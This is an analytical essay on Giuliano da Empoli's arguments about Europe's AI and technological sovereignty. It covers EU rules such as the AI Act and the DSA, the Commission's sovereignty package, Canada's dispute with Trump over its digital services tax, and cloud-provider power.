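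The book also includes an essay by the economist Daron Acemoglu on how the future of AI depends on human choices, and one on reform by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. The first essay after da Empoli's introduction is credited to Jianwei Xun, supposedly a philosopher from Hong Kong. It became known that same spring that Andrea Colamedici, an Italian writer and publisher, had invented Xun and used AI systems to help write his work. The invention somewhat supported the book's point about the manipulation of reality.

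A hostile French critic writing as letempsdessalauds argues in *Le Grand Continent, ou la géopolitique mondaine des petits Machiavel* that the introduction describes chaos well but is vague about the response. The critic says da Empoli defends humanism, European sovereignty and an "art of living" that lets individuals cultivate what makes them different, but doubts that fine phrases can match Silicon Valley's projects. Liberties similarly complains that da Empoli declines to ask what can be done in *The Hour of the Predator*. That is too harsh if his interviews count, because he does ask there, though his answers are short.

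### EU rules or 27 national systems?

Many European executives think the EU's own rules are the problem. Atlantico's *Siri / UE* (2026) warns that these rules could delay important AI products or keep them out of Europe. Apple already kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU until the spring of 2025 and blamed the DMA. Such delays hurt users and businesses that would have found the products useful, but they do little harm to European companies that compete with Apple and might even help them.

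Replying to Peduzzi, da Empoli discussed Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, France's best-known AI company. He said Mensch may be right to criticise some European rules, but that Mensch's main difficulty is reaching the necessary size with 27 different sets of labour law.

Mensch supports da Empoli's view less clearly than this suggests, because in July 2025 he and dozens of other executives signed an open letter asking the EU to postpone the AI Act's main obligations by two years. But other evidence supports it. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries were equivalent to a tariff of about 110% on services. Some economists think that figure is far too high, because the method can count a preference for local suppliers as a barrier, but even a fraction of it would be a serious handicap. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the AI Act's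 duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, when Europe's lag was already obvious. The Act therefore can't have caused the lag, though older data-protection rules may have contributed.

Money probably matters more than either the AI Act or labour law. France announced €655 million for AI in June 2026, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) calls derisory next to the hundreds of billions Americans are spending. Da Empoli could fairly answer that fragmentation also contributes to this funding gap, since Europe's capital markets are divided along national lines.

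His example of labour law raises a difficulty, however. National rules on dismissal or working hours often come from elections and long negotiations with unions, and they are the kind of limit on companies that he wants democracies to be able to set. Merging 27 national systems could produce a strong or a weak European standard, and he doesn't say which he expects.

### The Commission's sovereignty package and its critics

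On 3 June 2026, twelve days before Il Foglio published his interview, the European Commission presented a technological sovereignty package, consisting mainly of a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and a revision of the EU's Chips Act. The Commission had already set a goal of at least tripling Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and promised €20 billion for a few very large AI computing centres. Da Empoli did not mention the package to Peduzzi, and called for a model that "corresponds to us".

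The package and his request overlap, since a state can't set its own terms for AI if it has nowhere to run it. But more data centres in Europe won't necessarily change who is in charge. A centre near Paris may belong to an American company, use American chips and run an American model. A European owner wouldn't necessarily accept limits either, since Mensch's letter was a European company's request for fewer of them. By da Empoli's argument, a European AI champion would need as much supervision as an American one, just as China decided it had to restrain its own founders.

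Sceptics of industrial policy have a good case from recent experience. The Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors found this very unlikely and cited a Commission forecast of 11.7%. Intel also abandoned a planned factory in Magdeburg, for which Germany had offered about €10 billion. These setbacks don't prove that all such spending is wasted, but they suggest that subsidies alone won't bring independence quickly.

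Cecilia Rikap, an economist who studies Google, Amazon and Microsoft, has a different objection. In Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), she argues that attention to founders who side with the far right, such as Musk and Karp, can distract people from the roots of corporate power. She doesn't name da Empoli, but the point applies to him because he writes mostly about individuals, even though he calls the alliance of technology owners and nationalists structural. If Rikap is right, Europe would depend on its cloud suppliers nearly as much even with committed liberals running them all. According to the journal's introduction to her interview, the push for sovereignty can succeed only if it starts with democratic choice, which is close to da Empoli's position.

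Some articles in Le Grand Continent deal with the practical question more directly than da Empoli does. *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026) calls for a path between the illusion of total independence and acceptance of vassalage. *L'Europe détient la clef de la course à l'IA* (2026) argues that Europe holds the key to the AI race but has so far done little with it. Europe's most obvious leverage is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But ASML relies on American parts, which gives the US government a say in where it can sell.

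In his interviews with Peduzzi and Agenda Pública, da Empoli gave no figure for computing capacity or public funding, and named no duty in the AI Act that he would keep, tighten or drop. He also didn't say how much Europe should build before it risks the trade conflict he expects. Whether Europe builds first matters because dependence weakens enforcement. Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law, discusses in Feltri (2026), *Alberto Alemanno*, whether Europe can regulate the big technology companies while it relies on them for essential services. He says Japan, South Korea and Canada face the same problem, and suggests that alliances with such countries, perhaps including supply chain protection, could help.

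## Does he think democracies can still constrain the technology companies?

Da Empoli thinks democracies can still constrain the technology companies, provided their governments decide to. He gave much the same answer in 2025 and 2026, though he sounded gloomier in some interviews than in others.

He gave his starkest answer in an August 2025 interview with a Portuguese newspaper, parts of which the blog post *Europe Under Fire* (2025) translates. He said that either democracies impose their rules on digital life, or the "law of the strongest" that prevails online will take over private and public life, and "we will cease to have a democratic future". He called it a very humiliating moment for Europeans and described them as powerless and partly unable to defend themselves. But he repeated his argument from *L'Empire de l'ombre* that the predators attack Europe because it is an obstacle,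 and added that it should become a bigger one.

These statements are hard to reconcile, since a powerless Europe would not be an obstacle to anyone. He probably meant that Europe was not using the power it had, as he told Peduzzi the following June. The choice he offered is also too simple. X has accepted some of the Commission's demands and is fighting others in court, so European rules already partly apply in the digital world, and that situation could last for years.

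When Peduzzi told da Empoli in Venice that she knew he was very pessimistic about Europe, he answered that a European alternative was difficult and not coming fast enough, but that he did not think it impossible. He thought the open clash with the American bloc might help "a little" by making the threat visible, though American retaliation also makes it harder for Europe to act.

By November 2026 he sounded more encouraging. Glorieux, who interviewed him in Montreal for La Presse Canadienne, reports that he thinks democracies such as Canada can still resist. But he again called Europe's reaction humiliating, as he had in Portugal 15 months earlier. His judgement of Europe had hardly changed, and he was now talking to Canadians, whose leaders he praised.

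### "Le Fondateur"

Da Empoli was in Montreal to promote *Le Fondateur* ("The Founder"). Its hero, G., is a fallen political adviser who goes to work for Alexandre Zimmer, a technology magnate modelled on Peter Thiel. Zimmer's data-analysis company, Panoptik, resembles Palantir and is based in Marbella. In a favourable review, *Avis “Le Fondateur”*, Desbrières (2026) writes that Zimmer believes the world should run like a company, the strong may crush the weak, and innovation should be free of democracy.

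The title refers to a word that technology entrepreneurs increasingly use for themselves, and which reminds da Empoli of America's Founding Fathers. He told Glorieux that these men are founding "a new human condition" as well as companies, and will have written its rules themselves. Algorithms would replace people's choices, including their mistakes. Tonkin quotes a passage from the novel in which a "handful of men" adjust human experience as if they were turning a dimmer switch in their living room.

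This is a much larger claim than his complaint about Europe's unused laws, and a novel can't prove it. Thiel did write in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Palantir received early funding from the CIA's investment arm, and its critics object to software that supports Trump's deportations. Those facts show one founder's hostility to democracy and his company's close ties to the American state, but not a plan to remake human life.

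Zimmer, who can design tools that will govern the world, is unable to talk to the woman he loves. Da Empoli hopes this will make readers feel less helpless. "We are not facing gods, we are facing men", he told Glorieux, adding that people should not let themselves be too intimidated. This is sensible enough advice for nervous politicians, but a billionaire's loneliness doesn't prevent him from owning the software an army depends on.

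Atlantico's *« Le Fondateur » de Giuliano da Empoli* (2026) describes the novel's subject as a near-Faustian pact between technology and politics. If governments made a pact with the technology companies rather than being conquered by them, they bear more responsibility and have more room to act. They chose to buy Palantir's software and can plan to stop, though France has found this slow.

### The Canadian example

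Da Empoli told Glorieux that Canada and Europe face the same "alliance of predators". Last (2026) recounts in *Mark Carney's Plans Are Bigger Than Trump* that Trump put tariffs of up to 50% on hundreds of Canadian goods and that the White House promised to use "economic force" to annex the country.

According to Haski (2026), in *Il Canada corteggia l’Europa per fronteggiare Donald Trump*, Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister since March 2025, became a hero in Europe by flatly refusing Trump's trade terms. In January 2026 Carney spoke at Davos of a rupture in the world order. Martin Hullin, who works on technological sovereignty at the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, told The Logic (2026) that Carney was "a better European than we are at this stage".

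On 16 September 2026 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed that Canada become the EU's first associate state. Bloj (2026), in *Mark Carney y la nueva alianza transatlántica*, presents this as a way to turn a trade agreement into an "alliance for the future". Carney welcomed the idea in a speech to the European Parliament the next day and rejected Trump's threats over it, according to The Irish Times' *Europe and Canada ‘not fair weather allies’, Carney tells European Parliament* (2026).

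Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Vimy*, sympathetically explains Carney's reasoning that a sovereign country needs secure access to AI and semiconductors, as it does to food and fuel, but need not make everything itself. Carney argued that the stronger side's leverage "collapses well before complete independence is achieved". Da Empoli left open how much Europe must build before it can risk a trade conflict, a question Carney's argument addresses. A threat to withdraw a service loses much of its force once the customer has a tolerable substitute, even a worse one. Such substitutes exist for office software but barely exist for the most advanced AI chips.

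Carney has followed up some of this. Canada had already presented a plan for AI sovereignty in June, a day after the EU's package (PYMNTS, *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan*, 2026). In late October, Carney and the EU's leaders signed many agreements in Montreal. Pouvreau complains in a hostile article, *L’ « Alliance pour l’avenir » entre le Canada et l’UE* (2026), that they did so without the knowledge of either side's people. In November, Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). But having better suppliers and more allies does not in itself limit the platforms.

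Canada has done less well with the companies themselves. Its digital services tax charged large technology companies 3% of their revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On Friday 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks in retaliation, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Drops Tax That Infuriated Trump to Restart Talks* (2025). On Sunday, the government said it would rescind the tax "in anticipation of" a trade deal, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025). Within two days, the government gave up a power it plainly had, which is the behaviour da Empoli condemns in Europe.

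Four days after Carney's speech in Strasbourg, Yves-François Blanchet, the leader of the Bloc Québécois, asked him in Parliament whether he would reconsider dropping the digital services tax. Carney had also dropped the payments that streaming services owed towards Canadian content, and Blanchet said neither concession had brought progress with Washington. Carney refused, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Carney says he won’t backtrack on digital services tax, streamers’ CanCon payments*. Legree (2026), in *Carney shuts down idea of reviving digital services tax*, quotes his reason, that Canada did not need taxes "that impact affordability for Canadians". His reason has some merit, because Google had added a 2.5% fee to advertisements shown in Canada to cover the tax. But in June 2025 the government had given the trade talks as its reason for dropping the tax.

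An older Canadian law, the Online News Act of 2023, had mixed results. It required the largest platforms to pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

The EU has done better than Canada at using its powers over technology companies. It kept its digital laws through the tariff negotiations and went on to fine Google. Carney has stood up to Trump more openly than the Commission has, and da Empoli may have had that in mind, but that is different from using those powers. The dispute over the tax does support his diagnosis, since an American president used trade pressure to free technology companies from another country's law. Canada has about 41 million people and sent roughly three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024, so the EU could probably withstand pressure that Canada could not.

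### Billionaires and cloud companies

The economist Cecilia Rikap warns against paying too much attention to founders, though she grants that studying them is relevant. Her alternative looks at the companies' power, which da Empoli's approach leaves out. She told Green European Journal that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control several essential markets and also have an unusually wide view of the whole economy.

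Rikap compares the cloud to a supermarket for digital technology. Businesses rent computing power, software or AI models there, but can use them only while connected and never get the code. Even Nvidia's chips end up in the three companies' clouds. The companies also produce about 90% of their research jointly with thousands of other organisations and invest in start-ups, so they influence much work they don't own. Rikap calls their wide view a "panopticon", after the prison design attributed to Jeremy Bentham in which one guard can watch every inmate. Da Empoli named Zimmer's company after the same idea.

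A fine for misleading checkmarks affects none of this, but an existing law might eventually apply to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether the DMA should cover them.

Individuals do matter where one person can decide alone. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders could not have stopped him when he announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025. Microsoft's chief executive lacks that control, and the board can dismiss him. Da Empoli's portraits therefore help explain what happens on social media but are a poor guide to cloud computing.

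### His own political past

Da Empoli's think tank, Volta, belonged to an international network called Global Progress. Gastineau describes the network's members as heirs of Tony Blair who wanted a more moderate left, open to markets and willing to deregulate. Jim Messina was known for his use of big data in Obama's 2012 campaign, which Eric Schmidt had helped. In 2016 Messina came to Rome to advise on a constitutional referendum that would have increased Renzi's powers. Renzi lost the referendum and resigned.

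Renzi's government also courted the companies. In January 2016 Renzi received Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, as the company announced a training centre for app developers in Naples. Later that year he put Diego Piacentini, an Amazon executive, in charge of the government's digital programme. Italy had good reason to want investment, with youth unemployment near 40%. Some enforcement continued despite the government's friendliness. A few weeks before Cook's visit, Apple had agreed to pay the Italian tax authority €318 million.

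Da Empoli can fairly reply that he has described such meetings himself, and that he recognises the mistake because he saw people make it. His past doesn't make his present argument wrong. But the politicians in his scenes are mostly vain and dazzled, while those in Gastineau's account also had a policy of regulating less. This affects the remedy, because while a frightened government needs courage, one that believes rules hold back growth needs to be convinced that they don't. The Commission's proposal to postpone parts of the AI Act seems to come more from that belief than from fear.

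Gastineau also thinks da Empoli remains fascinated by speed. Giovanni Orsina, a political scientist in Rome, told him that Renzi had tried to outrun populism by acting first and borrowing some of its rhetoric. Tonkin similarly describes da Empoli's attitude to the technology owners as a "love-hate enchantment" and notes that warnings of authoritarian apocalypse can be "good box-office". A warning that sells well can still be true, though good sales reward exaggeration. The line above Tonkin's article describes da Empoli's foes as "in rapid retreat". There is little sign of retreat in the dispute over European law, in which the US Justice Department took X's side in September.

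### Enforcement after the damage

Da Empoli argues that attack is cheaper than defence online, which complicates his own advice. If he is right, a fine imposed two years later may punish a company without having protected anyone.

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a campaign that relied heavily on TikTok. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the vote, after the intelligence services had reported a coordinated online campaign in his favour. The European Commission did not open a case against TikTok under the Digital Services Act until 11 days after the annulment. Romania did not choose a president until the following May.

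The best reply is that the law can make attacks harder before they happen. The DSA's duty to reduce risks to elections applies in advance, and the Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases. If a ranking system stopped boosting enraging posts, any campaign that relied on them would reach fewer people, whoever ran it.

But preventive duties also need quick enforcement. An election campaign lasts only a few weeks, and the case about scam advertisements on Meta's platforms shows how slow enforcement can be. Da Empoli asks Europe to apply its existing laws, but setting a deadline for DSA cases would mean changing the law.
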